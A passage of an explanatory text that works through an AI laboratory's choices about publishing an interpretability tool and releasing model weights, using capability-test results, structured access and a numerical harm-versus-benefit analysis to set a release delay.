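If the team succeeds, the split doesn't work. The laboratory should then run the inspection function on its own servers, so outside researchers can examine models without seeing how the tool works.

The decision to withhold the training method assumes that rivals lack it, and could be reversed if they already have it. Publishing the whole tool brings safety forward by 1 month, compared with 0.7 months for the inspection function alone. Publishing the whole tool is therefore better if it brings dangerous capability forward by less than 0.3 months, or about nine days, as it would if most rivals already had something similar. Evidence that they do could come from their papers, or from new staff who may lawfully discuss what is widely known in the field.

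When deciding whether to release the weights, the laboratory worries more about misuse than about affecting when the next frontier model arrives. It trains a copy to be as good as possible at cyberattacks and gives it the best available harness. The copy takes over a simulated company network in five of ten attempts, compared with one of ten for the best open-weight model, modified with equal effort. In biology, the copy offers no measurable capability beyond existing open models, because the laboratory filtered its training data.

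Many of the research benefits are possible without a full release. The laboratory lets 30 outside groups use its servers to record and alter the model's activations and to retrain the model. It gives security teams early access so that they can patch the flaws the model finds. It also releases the weights of a much smaller model for everyone else.

To choose a release date, the laboratory measures harm and benefit in the same units. Releasing now would cause an expected harm of 100, and each month of patching removes a fifth of the remaining harm. Without structured access, each month of waiting would lose 8 units of benefit. The laboratory would then wait five months, because the fifth month removes 8.2 units of harm and the sixth only 6.6. But the 30 groups and the security teams with structured access already secure half of the benefit, so each month of waiting loses only 4 units. The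 best delay is therefore eight months, because the eighth month removes 4.2 units of harm and the ninth only 3.4. About 17 units of harm remain at that point. If the model will stay useful for another seven months, a full release adds 28 units of benefit, which is more than the remaining harm, so the laboratory should release the model.

That answer depends on several assumptions. If the model will be obsolete four months after the release, the remaining benefit is only 16, slightly less than the harm, so the laboratory should never release the weights. If an equally capable open-weight model appears in the third month, most of the harm will happen whatever the laboratory does. The laboratory can then release earlier, provided its own tests still show that the release would add more benefit than harm.

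The case for delay also depends on defenders installing patches. If they remove only 3% of the harm each month instead of a fifth, the first month of waiting removes 3 of harm but gives up 4 of benefit, so further delay isn't worthwhile. But releasing immediately would still do more harm than good, because the harm of 100 exceeds the 60 of benefit that a full release would add over the 15 months. The laboratory should keep the weights closed and focus on getting the patches installed.

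A bad result in biology would be harder to reverse. If the modified copy gave substantial help with making a pathogen, eight months of patching software would not reduce that risk, and vaccines and air filters could take years. The laboratory shouldn't set a release date for those weights. It could train a new version without the dangerous material and run the same tests on it.
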